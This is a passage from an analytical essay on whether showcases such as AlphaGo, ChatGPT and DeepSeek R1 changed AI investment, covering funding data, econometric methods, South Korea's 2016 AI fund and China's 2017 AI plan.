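Ding's observation would be weak evidence about AlphaGo anyway. Of those 36 months, 26 were over before the match began. And if a series has always grown by more than 26 percent a year, its running total at least doubles every three years (1.26³ ≈ 2), so the latest three years always account for at least as much investment as all the earlier years combined. The global series was already growing faster than that before AlphaGo. The observation therefore shows that investment was growing fast, but not that it sped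 up in 2016.

The sums were also still small. Ding gave total investment in Chinese AI companies for 2012–2016 as $2.6 billion, against $17.2 billion in the United States. A few large deals could transform a total like that, and in 2017 they did. ABI Research's *Chinese AI Startups Overtake American Peers for Venture Capital Investments* (2018) is the original source of a widely repeated comparison for that year:

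| 2017 | Venture funding | Deals | Average per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $4.9 billion | 19 | $258 million |
| United States | $4.4 billion | 155 | $28 million |

By this count, Chinese start-ups overtook American ones in 2017, the year after the Seoul match and the year of both the Wuzhen match and the AI plan. But the United States would have led if China had had two fewer average-sized deals. ABI Research named ByteDance, which had raised more than $3 billion, as the best-funded of the Chinese companies. ByteDance's main products were a news app and a short-video app that used AI to choose what each person saw. Whether its funding counts as AI investment depends on the definition used, and that choice could change which country led.

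China's lead lasted a year. ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check* (2019) reports that American start-ups raised $9.7 billion in 2018, up 120 percent, while Chinese start-ups raised $7.4 billion, up 54 percent. If the 2017 figures were a response to AlphaGo and the Chinese government's plan, we would have to explain why investment then grew more than twice as fast in the United States. Stanford HAI, using different data, found that China's exceptional year for private investment was 2018. Because the two trackers disagree about the peak year, they are little help in tying the peak to an event.

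The trackers' amounts also differ. ABI Research put venture investment in AI start-ups worldwide at $4 billion in 2016 and $10.7 billion in 2017. The 2021 Stanford edition put private investment in AI start-ups at about $23 billion for 2017, more than twice as much. Combining ABI's 2016 figure with Stanford's 2017 figure would create a break that neither tracker recorded.

Chinese public money is even harder to follow. Stanford HAI cited an estimate that government guidance funds (state-run investment funds) put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The private series for 2013–2023 totals $103.7 billion in the 2024 edition. According to Ding, the city of Tianjin alone announced a $5 billion AI fund in June 2017. By ABI Research's count, all Chinese AI start-ups together raised about that much from venture investors that year. Chinese officials could therefore have reacted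 strongly with little effect on the private data, and dated government documents are a better place to look for such a reaction.

### Training runs and the place of AlphaGo

Computing power avoids some of these problems, because renaming a training run doesn't change the number of calculations in it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much computation developers used to train more than 100 notable AI systems since the 1950s. The amount doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, then about every six months as deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took over. Around late 2015, a separate class of larger models appeared that needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as other systems of the time.

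The move to very large training runs began at least five months before the Seoul match, so the claim that the match started it fails a hoop test. This break falls close to the match and looks like the kind a showcase might cause, but AlphaGo was itself one of the first models in the new class. It had already beaten Fan Hui in October 2015, so DeepMind had done that training before others had any public victory to react to.

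AlphaGo and the large models that followed probably shared causes. Sevilla and colleagues pointed to the budgets of large corporations, which could pay for training runs that others could not. Better chips and earlier successes of deep learning would also have encouraged several companies to try larger models at about the same time.

The match could still have led rivals to join the trend sooner or in greater numbers. Testing that would require knowing when companies other than Google approved their first very large training runs, which the series does not record. It dates models by publication, which may come months after the decision to train them, and it includes only systems that became notable, so it omits projects that failed or stayed secret. Once the largest models had appeared, their training computation doubled about every ten months, more slowly than the six-month doubling of the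 wider trend. In terms of the equation above, the series has a jump in level (*c*) around the time of AlphaGo but no increase in growth (*d*).

### The comparison with ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a useful check on the method because few people doubt that it affected spending. If total corporate investment is a good measure of a public demonstration's effect, it should show a break after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

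Stanford HAI's figures show that worldwide corporate AI investment fell from $253 billion in 2022 to $201 billion in 2023, then returned to $253 billion in 2024. The same three-year projection puts investment 35 percent below trend in 2023 and 24 percent below in 2024. Investment rose above the trend only in 2025, when it jumped to $582 billion, 64 percent more than projected. The two years below trend are weak evidence that ChatGPT reduced investment, because the trend includes an exceptional peak of $361 billion in 2021, and investment had already fallen by 30 percent in 2022, a year that was nearly over when ChatGPT appeared. Our World in Data warned that interest rates and investors' mood can also move the series for reasons unrelated to AI.

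The reaction is clear in a narrower category, generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). According to Stanford HAI, private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly nine times the 2022 figure, while private investment in AI as a whole fell by 7.2 percent. These figures imply that private investment in all other AI fell by about 30 percent, from roughly $101 billion to $71 billion. Some investors may have moved money from other kinds of AI to generative AI, while others withdrew. Some start-ups may have changed how they described themselves. The figures show a break in what the money was for, but they leave open whether ChatGPT increased the total.

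By 2025 the total had risen, though a small number of deals accounted for much of it. Stanford HAI counted 28 funding rounds of more than $1 billion that year, up from 15 in 2024. OpenAI's $40 billion round was almost 12 percent of the world's private AI investment. When one round is that large, its closing date can move a noticeable share of the total from one year to the next.

Capital expenditure figures cover the large companies that private-investment data leave out. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $31.5 billion in 2022, $32.3 billion in 2023 and $52.5 billion in 2024 in its annual accounts. Google was the rival that ChatGPT threatened most directly, yet Alphabet's capital expenditure hardly changed in the first full year after ChatGPT's release, then rose by 63 percent in the second. Data centres take time to plan and build, so a delayed response is plausible. But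 a longer delay leaves more time for other causes, including the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the first revenue from the new products. The figures also include offices and ordinary servers, so Alphabet could have shifted spending towards AI in 2023 without changing the total.

Chip sales picked up sooner. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. We would expect such fast growth in the year after ChatGPT's release if that demonstration set off a rush for chips.

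A better chip would also increase computing power. Nvidia announced in September 2022 that its H100, a much faster successor to its main AI chip, was in full production. Buyers who spent as much as before would have received more computing power once the H100 was available, so part of the sixfold growth came from the better chip rather than larger budgets. A revenue series would separate these two causes better. We would also need the growth rate before 2023 to know how unusual a sixfold increase was.

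If these problems were solved and a clear break remained, it would show that buyers acted differently from 2023 onwards, which would count against the idea that spending followed its old path. It would not show how long the old path would otherwise have lasted, since the release of GPT-4 might have set off the same rush four months later.

### Hiring indices and a failed pre-trend test

Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, looked for a break in hiring and employment figures for European countries when ChatGPT was released. These figures don't measure investment, but hiring is one way companies respond to a new technology, and the problems the study found also apply to spending data.

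Four of its designs used annual data and treated November 2022 as the date of the event. They compared countries more exposed to AI with countries less exposed, measuring exposure by the kinds of work people did there in 2018. If ChatGPT caused the two groups to diverge, they should have been moving in parallel before its release. A pre-trend test checks this. A low *p*-value means that differences as large as those observed before the event would be unlikely if the groups had been moving in parallel, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as a failure.

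| Outcome | Measure of exposure | *p*-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the AI-hiring index | Employment | 0.010 | Fails |
| Change in the AI-hiring index | Employment | 0.015 | Fails |
| Level of the AI-hiring index | Core digital work | 0.024 | Fails |
| Growth in total employment | Employment | 0.100 | Does not fail |

A separate design with monthly data also failed, at 0.017. In all four failures, the countries were already on different paths before ChatGPT existed, so an analyst who looked only at the later years could mistake the continuation of an earlier difference for an effect of ChatGPT. The design that did not fail found no significant change in employment after 2022. These comparisons could not isolate an effect of ChatGPT on hiring, but they do not rule one out.

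The index compares the growth of AI-skilled hiring with the growth of all hiring, so it can rise because companies hire more AI specialists or because they hire fewer other workers. The publisher does not release the two counts, and Bertamini and colleagues proved that no statistical adjustment to the ratio alone can recover the missing information. AI's share of venture capital is ambiguous in the same way, since it would have risen after ChatGPT if investors had put the same amount into AI and less into other industries.

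They also found that two downloads of the same index did not match. Of the 208 country-year combinations in both versions, at least 81 were positive in one version but not in the other. They could find no public notice explaining the revision. Their venture-capital data were also inconsistent. The supplier's total for the European Union in 2025 was $39.5 billion, but its figures for the member states added up to only $13.8 billion. That gap is far larger than the effect most studies of a showcase would be trying to detect.

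## Comparison groups and share prices: who was not exposed?

A researcher can estimate what a rival would have spent without the demonstration by looking at similar organisations that were not exposed to it, instead of extending the rival's earlier trend. Such organisations are hard to find in AI, and the studies with the best data mostly measure something other than rivals' spending.

### Two methods and their assumptions

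Difference-in-differences compares the change in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed one over the same period. The figures below are invented.

| AI spending ($ million) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed rivals | 100 | 180 | +80 |
| Comparison group | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Estimated effect | | | +50 |

The comparison group's $30 million is an estimate of the growth that would have happened anyway, for instance because chips became cheaper. The estimate works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the showcase, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can observe whether that is true, so researchers rely on pre-trend tests like the ones the European hiring data failed.

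Comparing spending in dollars rather than percentages can also make a showcase seem to have an effect when it had none. Suppose one company spends $100 million, another spends $10 million, and both increase their spending by 50 percent for the same reason. The larger company's increase is $45 million bigger, which could be mistaken for an effect of the showcase, even though the percentage increases are identical. This mistake is easy to make because the rivals most exposed to a showcase are often the largest.

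Researchers in finance use event studies to measure how a share price departs from its expected path around a dated event. They estimate how the share usually moves with the market, then subtract the predicted return from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

The terms *a* and *b* come from data for the months before the event. The estimated effect is the sum of the abnormal returns over a chosen window. The method assumes that investors learned the news within the window, that prices adjusted before it closed, and that nothing else important happened to those companies during it.

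### Everyone hears of a famous showcase

No large rival could have missed a match with 200 million viewers. Researchers can still compare more exposed rivals with less exposed ones, but that measures only the difference between their reactions. In the table above, suppose that $20 million of the comparison group's increase was a reaction to the showcase. Without the showcase, each group would have spent $10 million more. The showcase added $70 million in one group and $20 million in the other, or $90 million in all, but the method still gives the difference between them, $50 million.

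Rivals also react to one another. A company may ignore a showcase and then invest because a competitor did. That investment is part of the showcase's total effect, but the method subtracts it if the company is in the comparison group.

Competition for scarce chips can push the estimate the other way. Suppose both groups would have raised their spending from $100 million to $130 million, but the exposed rivals buy $20 million of chips that the comparison group wanted. The exposed rivals then spend $150 million and the comparison group spends $110 million. The method gives an effect of $40 million, although the two groups' combined spending is still $260 million.

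A laboratory does not need an account to learn that a competitor's chatbot works, so laboratories in countries without access to the product may still have been exposed to its demonstration. Comparing countries by access makes more sense for studying ChatGPT as a tool. *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) compared 120 countries that had access to ChatGPT at its launch with 27 that did not, and found that access increased code uploads, projects and active developers per head on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

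ChatGPT was officially unavailable in China, but *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) noted that news of it spread there immediately through the media and professional networks. Within weeks, Chinese technology firms were using the model through proxy connections and accounts registered abroad. A comparison based on official access would count Baidu and Alibaba as unexposed, although both soon released their own chatbots.

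### Share prices after ChatGPT

The best-known study of ChatGPT and share prices combines the two methods. In *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify 19,265 work tasks by whether people could do them more effectively with ChatGPT. They grouped the tasks by occupation and used public employee profiles to estimate how many people each listed US firm employed in each occupation. They then sorted the firms into five groups by exposure.

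Between 30 November and 14 December 2022, shares in the most exposed group earned 0.44 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed group, a gap of almost 5 percent over the two weeks. The two groups showed no obvious difference in trend beforehand, and the gap did not reverse afterwards.

The size of the effect depends on the length of the window. Eisfeldt and colleagues chose two weeks because Twitter users paid most attention to the release in that period. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023), the first version of the study, found that prices kept diverging for several weeks and that the gap exceeded 9 percent by the end of March 2023. A longer window captures more of a slow reaction, but extending it to the end of March also includes the release of GPT-4 on 14 March.

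Eisfeldt and colleagues count a firm as exposed if its staff do work that ChatGPT might help with or replace, whether or not the firm competes with OpenAI. Their result stayed the same when they left out the technology and professional-services sectors. Those sectors include most of OpenAI's likely competitors, so the result provides little evidence about those competitors' research budgets.

A study limited to true rivals would still have to infer spending from share prices. A share price reflects expected profits, which extra spending can raise or lower. Suppose ChatGPT leads a competitor to spend an extra $10 billion on AI. The company's value rises by $2 billion if investors expect that money to bring in $12 billion, but falls by $3 billion if they expect it to bring in $7 billion.

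### New firms after ChatGPT

Counts of new firms measure what people did, so they avoid the need to interpret investors' expectations. Cai and colleagues divided China into 166,156 cells of about five square kilometres each. They treated a cell as exposed if anyone there had applied for an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, which was true of 6.1 percent of cells. They compared the number of new firms in exposed and unexposed cells within the same city, before and after ChatGPT's release.

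The exposed cells gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. Across all exposed cells, that comes to roughly 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0 percent of new firms in China. The two groups showed no sign of different trends beforehand. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers defined exposure using other kinds of patent, and it averaged about zero when they assigned exposure to cells at random.

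These checks support the local comparison more strongly than the national total. The figure of 51,000 assumes that ChatGPT had no effect in the other cells. The true total is higher if ChatGPT also encouraged people to start firms there, and lower if some founders registered in a technology district instead of a few kilometres away.

Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, studied Product Hunt, a website where people launch digital products. Launches rose by 40 percent, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, but that comparison has no control group. The study's difference-in-differences estimate compares solo founders with teams. By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90 percent more than team launches. Teams could use ChatGPT too, so this estimate measures the shift towards solo founders, not the number of launches ChatGPT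 caused.

Neither study measures a reaction by OpenAI's competitors. ChatGPT was a tool as well as a demonstration, and founders could use it to write code, advertisements and legal documents. In China, the number of new firms rose most in fields such as retail and business services. Small firms, with registered capital below 1 million yuan (about $140,000), accounted for the whole increase, while fewer large firms started up. Companies that small are unlikely to train a competing model. Founders could not use AlphaGo to start a business, so this effect has no counterpart in 2016.

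### DeepSeek R1: did spending follow share prices?

Investors' reaction to DeepSeek R1 can be checked against what companies said they would spend. On 27 January 2025, investors sold chip shares heavily, partly because they feared that cheaper AI models would reduce demand for chips. The table takes the share price falls reported in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* and subtracts the 3.1 percent fall in the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology shares.

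| Company | Main role | Change on the day | Relative to the Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvell | Sells chips | −19.1% | −16.0 points |
| Broadcom | Sells chips | −17.4% | −14.3 points |
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Almost −17% | About −14 points |
| Alphabet | Buys chips | −4.2% | −1.1 points |
| Microsoft | Buys chips | −2.1% | +1.0 point |

This event study is crude because it assumes that every share normally moves one for one with the index. Even so, investors clearly distinguished between companies that sell chips and companies that mostly buy them.

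DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, a week before share prices fell, so measuring prices for only a day or two around the release would miss the fall. A period long enough to include the fall would also include the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure plan, which sent AI shares up sharply on 22 January.

Meta, one of the largest chip buyers, did not lower the upper figure in its 2025 spending plan after chip shares fell, as would be expected if the fall were a good guide to spending. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced spending of up to $65 billion in the week before the sell-off, according to Fortune (2025). Two days after the sell-off, Meta (2025) gave investors a range of $60–65 billion, compared with $39.2 billion spent in 2024.

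Alphabet announced on 4 February that it would spend about $75 billion in 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. Analysts had expected about $58 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *Alphabet plans massive capex hike, reports cloud revenue growth slowed* (2025). Alphabet's shares then fell 8–9 percent in late trading, partly on fears that it would spend too much on AI, though it had also missed a revenue target for its cloud business. About a week earlier, shares of companies that sell chips to buyers like Alphabet had fallen on fears of too little AI spending.

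Share prices were therefore a poor guide to these two companies' plans for 2025, but R1 may still have affected those plans. Zuckerberg gave his figure after R1 came out, so Meta may already have taken it into account. The $58 billion for Alphabet was analysts' estimate, not the company's earlier plan, and Alphabet might have chosen a figure higher or lower than $75 billion without R1.

Even the direction of R1's effect is uncertain. A more efficient model needs fewer chips for each task but makes more tasks worth doing. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* compared this with the economist William Jevons's 1865 observation that more efficient steam engines had increased demand for coal.

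### What a better design looks like: failed drug trials

In drug development, researchers can track, project by project, how companies respond to one another's results. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied what companies did with their own projects after a competitor abandoned a project. The data covered 10,639 projects, each pairing one drug with one disease area, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works.

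Krieger classified each failure by how close the failed drug was to a company's own project, based on whether the two targeted the same disease, worked through the same biological mechanism, or both. Krieger then compared projects whose developers had just received news of such a failure with projects at the same stage, of the same age and in the same disease area whose developers had not.

| What the two projects shared | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own project, within two quarters |
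|---|---|
| Disease only | No significant change |
| Mechanism only | +17% |
| Disease and mechanism | +109% |

Companies dropped about 1.2 percent of projects in an average quarter, so the largest effect would raise the rate to roughly 2.5 percent. A general industry downturn would not produce this pattern, because it would also affect projects that did not share a mechanism with the failed drug. The rates also did not change significantly in the three quarters before the news.

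Prior knowledge also mattered. Developers whose drugs had reached phase III had more results of their own, and they did not respond significantly to phase II failures. This fits the earlier model of confirmation.

Companies ended 463 projects soon after the failure of a competitor's drug with the same mechanism. Krieger also roughly estimated that, without learning from competitors, they would have ended 129 fewer projects over the period studied. Attributing all 463 to the news would therefore overstate the number of additional terminations by a factor of about 3.6. Some of the others happened sooner because of the news, and some would have happened at the same time anyway.

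Drug companies leave unusually good records. They register their trials and usually disclose when they stop a project, so Krieger could date both the news and the response. Failures happened at many different times, so projects not yet affected could serve as the comparison group. Common causes were also less of a concern than in most industries. According to Krieger, little besides trial results is likely to change every developer's view of a drug at once by phase II.

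AI research offers few of these advantages. There have been only a handful of famous showcases, and cheaper chips reach most laboratories at around the same time. Laboratories also do not have to register new projects. A drug company that reacts to a failure ends a project already on record, while a laboratory that reacts to a showcase may start a new one. Outsiders cannot list the projects that laboratories considered but never started. Krieger added that successes are harder to study than failures because companies may reveal them over several announcements. OpenAI, for example, revealed GPT-3 in stages.

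### Possible comparison groups for AI

One option is to compare rivals that differed in prior knowledge. Companies whose researchers had studied AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui should have reacted less to the Seoul match. The researchers' earlier publications could help identify these companies. But they were probably already expanding their AI work faster than other companies. If so, using them as the comparison group would hide some of the match's effect on the others. The researchers who understood the first win also may not have controlled their companies' budgets.

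Go was more popular in some countries than in others long before AlphaGo, for reasons unrelated to computing. A researcher could compare government AI budgets in countries where the game is popular, such as South Korea and China, with budgets elsewhere. But there are few such countries. If South Korea is the only exposed country in a group of 20, luck alone would give it the largest increase one time in 20. South Korea and China also have large electronics industries and governments that actively direct industrial investment, so their AI budgets might have grown faster than others even without any match.

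Comparing research areas looks more promising, because it can be done within a single company and most resembles Krieger's measure of closeness. AlphaGo was strong evidence for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, but much weaker evidence for machine translation. GPT-3 was evidence for large language models. The two demonstrations came four years apart, so reinforcement learning and large language models could each serve as the comparison group for the other. Dated job advertisements and research papers could show when companies moved staff.

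Such a study could detect a shift in spending between research areas but badly misstate the change in total spending. Suppose a laboratory moves $10 million from translation to reinforcement learning after AlphaGo's victory. Difference-in-differences would subtract translation's $10 million loss from reinforcement learning's $10 million gain and give an effect of $20 million, even though the laboratory's total budget has not changed.

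## South Korea's 2016 AI fund: how much of the money was new

South Korea is the case in which a government funding announcement most closely followed a public AI demonstration. AlphaGo won its last game against Lee Sedol on 15 March 2016. Two days later, the government announced that it would put 1 trillion won (about $863 million) into AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught the country the importance of AI "before it is too late". The journal Nature reported the announcement and her remark in a passage quoted in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*, but cautioned that the money might already have been allocated to AI. Budget figures from 2016 allow a rough estimate of how much was new.

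### What the government promised

The trillion won was public money. The 3.5 trillion won figure that also circulated included 2.5 trillion that the government expected from companies.

Very little of that private money had a named source. Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* reported that Samsung, LG Electronics, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Hyundai Motor had agreed to join a new research institute. Each planned to invest about 3 billion won, for a total of about 18 billion won, less than 1 percent of the expected 2.5 trillion. The science ministry said it would fund the institute's core research projects once the companies had set it up, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*.

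### The budget arithmetic

The five years began with 2016, and the government had already budgeted 138.8 billion won for AI that year. This left 861.2 billion won for 2017–2020, or about 215 billion a year if spread evenly, 55 percent more than in 2016.

How much of the trillion was additional depends on how the 2016 budget would have grown without the match.

| Yearly growth without the match | Five-year total (billion won) | Additional spending (billion won) |
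|---|---|---|
| None | 694 | 306 |
| 5% | 767 | 233 |
| 10% | 847 | 153 |
| 18% | 993 | 7 |

Unless the AI budget would otherwise have shrunk, the government would have spent at least 69 percent of the announced sum anyway. If the budget would otherwise have grown by slightly more than 18 percent a year, the government would have spent the full sum anyway.

The most useful estimate of that growth comes from *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a 2016 paper on priorities for AI research funding by Lee Dong-wook (이동욱), an analyst at KISTEP, the state institute that evaluates and plans government research. Lee projected existing spending to 2020 from a slightly lower 2016 figure of 135.2 billion won. The second row of the next table spreads the rest of the trillion won evenly over the last four years.

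| Billion won | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection of existing spending | 135.2 | 142.0 | 145.4 | 155.1 | 166.4 | 744.1 |
| Announced plan | 135.2 | 216.2 | 216.2 | 216.2 | 216.2 | 1,000 |
| Difference | 0 | 74.2 | 70.8 | 61.1 | 49.8 | 255.9 |

The projection grows by about 5 percent a year. Lee Dong-wook concluded that the announced total could include roughly 260 billion won of extra investment, or about a quarter of it.

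That estimate is probably too high. A projection from 2016 spending is likely to leave out programmes that ministries would have got approved later, and new AI programmes had been starting every year or two. The largest was Exobrain, a question-answering system launched in 2013, which received about 8 billion won a year in public money. If the government had started one more programme of that size in each year from 2017 to 2020, existing plans would have cost another 80 billion won, and the additional spending would fall to about 176 billion won.

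It would be better to use the actual growth rate before 2016, but the available figures do not cover the same things. Kim (2016), in *인공지능 동향분석과 국가차원 정책제언*, an article on national AI policy, put the science ministry's 2015 AI budget at 38 billion won. Compared with Lee Dong-wook's total of 138.8 billion won for 2016, this would suggest that spending more than tripled in the year before the fund. But the 38 billion was part of one ministry's software research budget, while Lee's total includes 47.6 billion won for brain science and brain engineering. Only 2.9 billion won of Lee's total went to machine learning, the field that produced AlphaGo.

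### What was ready before the match

The two-day gap suggests that much of the plan already existed, and South Korean officials had been working on AI policy for years. The Exobrain programme was meant to run for ten years and cost 107 billion won, 80 billion of it public, according to Science Times' *사람과 의사소통하는 인공지능 컴퓨터 개발 착수* (2013). Its first goal was software that could compete with people in a quiz, as IBM's Watson had done on American television in 2011. Watson's appearance may have partly inspired the programme.

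In August 2015, two months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, researchers at ETRI, a state electronics laboratory, began a study of AI policy for the president's science advisory council. *인공지능 분야 국가경쟁력 제고 및 사업화 혁신 방안* (오, 윤; 2015), the resulting report, reached the council's secretariat on 16 December. It attributed South Korea's weak position to low investment and the lack of a national support system. Its proposals included a committee to coordinate the ministries' separate AI plans, long-term research modelled on American and European brain projects, and shared computing facilities for small companies.

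Kim, who also worked at ETRI, made similar proposals and wanted a coordinating office inside the presidential residence. The journal accepted Kim's article on 7 March 2016, two days before the first game in Seoul. Kim mentioned AlphaGo as one example among many and paid far more attention to what other governments were doing. Japan had declared 2016 its first year of AI and was raising public spending on AI research from about $75 million a year to about $170 million. South Korean ministers would have faced pressure to respond to Japan even if AlphaGo had never played in Seoul.

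These documents show that the government's advisers wanted a national AI programme before the match, but they do not mention the trillion won or show that the finance ministry had agreed to pay. Kim complained that the science ministry's AI projects received less than 200 million won each on average and had to produce results quickly, which suggests that the advocates had been getting less than they wanted. If so, the match may have been a pretext and still have led to additional spending. A rejected budget request from 2015 would be much better evidence of this than Kim's complaint.

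It is harder to tell whether the institute was planned before the match. On 15 March, two days before President Park's speech, ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reported that the science ministry had decided to "speed up" its work on AI. The ministry would support a privately run institute, to open in the first half of the year, and would launch flagship research projects. Two main parts of Park's announcement were therefore already public. "Speed up" implies that some work was under way, but Lee Sedol had already lost three games by then, so the article cannot prove that the institute predated the match as a plan. It seems unlikely that six large companies agreed on equal contributions in the eight days after the first game, though South Korean companies have sometimes agreed quickly to requests from the president's office.

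The same article reported that on 14 March the trade ministry said it would raise yearly research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion to 20 billion won. This promised increase of 7 billion won a year is smaller but easier to interpret than the trillion-won announcement, which did not include an earlier budget for comparison.

Some critics objected to the kind of programme the ministry was planning. Lee Min-hwa, a professor at the technical university KAIST, told ETNews that open-source projects would do more for the industry than large government-led ones, and that the rules on data and cloud computing urgently needed reform. On that view, the size of the budget was a poor measure of how well the country had responded.

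### What happened to the plan

In May, according to ETNews, a committee under the prime minister added AI to the national technology strategy and called for language and vision systems to reach the market by 2018. Exobrain's original timetable had left work on commercial technology for its last phase, from 2020 to 2023. If the two plans referred to the same technology, the government had moved the schedule of an existing programme forward by at least two years.

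In August the government chose AI as one of its national strategic projects and gave it a budget of 768 billion won. Lee Dong-wook listed this beside the trillion won without saying whether one included the other, so the combined 1.77 trillion won could count much of the money twice. The paper also described fierce competition for the new grants among ministries and companies, some of which were relabeling existing projects as AI. Official totals could therefore reach a trillion won even if some laboratories continued the same work under a new name.

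The institute opened in October 2016, missing its first-half target, according to slides from the state software policy institute SPRI. The ministry had called the new institute, later known as AIRI, a future "pivot" of the country's AI research. BounceWatch's *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)*, an entry in a start-up directory, lists 14 employees and describes work on financial software and conversational characters, which is far from what the ministry promised. A directory entry is weak evidence about staff numbers, and the institute may once have been larger.

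The government had also been preparing the wider strategy since the spring. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* noted that the ministry had promised a comprehensive plan for later in the year. The government published it on 27 December 2016, according to *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* (Sung and Hwang, 2017). By then parliament had impeached Park over a corruption scandal, and the Constitutional Court removed her from office in March 2017.

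Park's removal affects the calculation because South Korea's parliament votes on the budget one year at a time. Her government could announce a five-year total, but a different government drew up the budgets for 2018, 2019 and 2020. In equal instalments, those three years would account for about 646 billion won, nearly two-thirds of the trillion. To find out how much of the promised increase arrived, a researcher would need the final accounts for all five years, using the government's 2016 definition of AI.

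Two professors who spoke to the South China Morning Post for *Now it's personal* in 2017 were not yet impressed. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, said that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" since the match. He also said that officials had paid AI little attention before then, but Exobrain and the 2015 studies count against that claim. Kim Yeoung-hwan of KAIST saw little change in the country's AI strength, but thought that government and business had at least begun to see why AI mattered.

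### Which of the four questions the fund answers

The evidence that the match influenced the government is strongest for the announcement. The government already had the elements of an AI strategy in early 2016 and would probably have published one that year, but it is hard to explain the date, the president's words or the prominence of the launch without the match. A World Bank paper co-written by a specialist in information technology policy described the ministry's strategy as a response to "soaring public attention". The match shaped the announcement even if officials used it as a pretext.

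The evidence supports a planned increase in total spending of 150 to 260 billion won ($130–225 million at the exchange rate of the time), assuming that the budget would otherwise have grown by 5 to 10 percent a year. This is an upper estimate of the match's effect, because Japan's spending and the ministry's earlier work could account for part of the increase.

It is less clear whether the match brought spending forward. At the 5 percent growth in Lee Dong-wook's projection, the yearly budget would not have reached 216 billion won until about 2025, so on that projection the plan brought spending forward by several years. But growth that slow was unlikely to last. In June 2025 a later government planned to invest more than 16 trillion won in AI over five years, according to Asia Business Daily's *"AI Highway" to Be Built Nationwide*. Some other event would have pushed the budget up well before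 2025, perhaps as early as the autumn of 2016, when the American government published its own AI plans.

A delay of a few months might not have changed the spending. South Korea's government sends its budget for the coming year to parliament in early September, so the same 2017 budget could have funded a strategy announced in March 2016 or in July. The 2016 budget was already set before AlphaGo played its first game in Seoul.

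It also matters whether the money moved towards the kind of AI that AlphaGo had demonstrated. In Lee Dong-wook's survey, experts ranked machine learning as the most important of six core AI technologies, but it received only about 6 percent of the core funding. Lee's paper recommended putting the extra money into machine learning, brain-inspired chips and systems that combine several kinds of intelligence. A sharp rise in machine learning's share of the budget after 2016 would be good evidence that priorities had changed, provided that the projects were new.

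## China's 2017 AI plan: what the documents and their drafters show

South Korea's government announced its AI fund two days after the Seoul match. China's cabinet, the State Council, completed its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan) on 8 July 2017, almost 16 months after the match, and released it on 20 July. Over those 16 months, Chinese officials and their advisers produced a series of dated documents, so a researcher can check what they had already decided at each stage.

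In its 2017 plan, the State Council set output targets for companies in China's core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan a year (about $22.5 billion) by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. The Chinese text of the plan contains no spending total. The State Council promised more public money, but also told officials to make full use of existing funds and research centres. We therefore cannot use the plan to work out how much China spent because of AlphaGo, but we can use it to help judge whether AlphaGo changed the government's decisions and their timing.

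### The case for AlphaGo

The best-known evidence comes from two professors who advised on the plan. They anonymously told the New York Times in 2017 that AlphaGo's victory was a "Sputnik moment". In Ding's retelling, the victory led officials to reconsider the country's AI strategy immediately. The professors' account matters because they had some contact with the drafting, unlike most people who tell the story.

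Ding himself called AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol a turning point in China's view of AI, and he cited the armed forces' reaction. In April 2016, thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, took part in a workshop on what the match meant for military command. The workshop's title mentioned the match, so there is little doubt that the match prompted it.

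In *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee argued more broadly that AlphaGo's victories gave Chinese investors, entrepreneurs and officials a new urgency about AI. He noted that the government issued its plan less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. Lee knew many of the people he described, but he was also investing in Chinese AI companies, which gave him a reason to present the boom as historic.

Chinese web searches for AI jumped after the Seoul match, which fits this account. The jump on Baidu, China's main search engine, was the biggest of 2016, according to a Wuzhen Institute report that Ding cited. Searches measure public curiosity rather than ministers' thinking, but a minister who wants money for AI has an easier task when millions of people have just looked it up.

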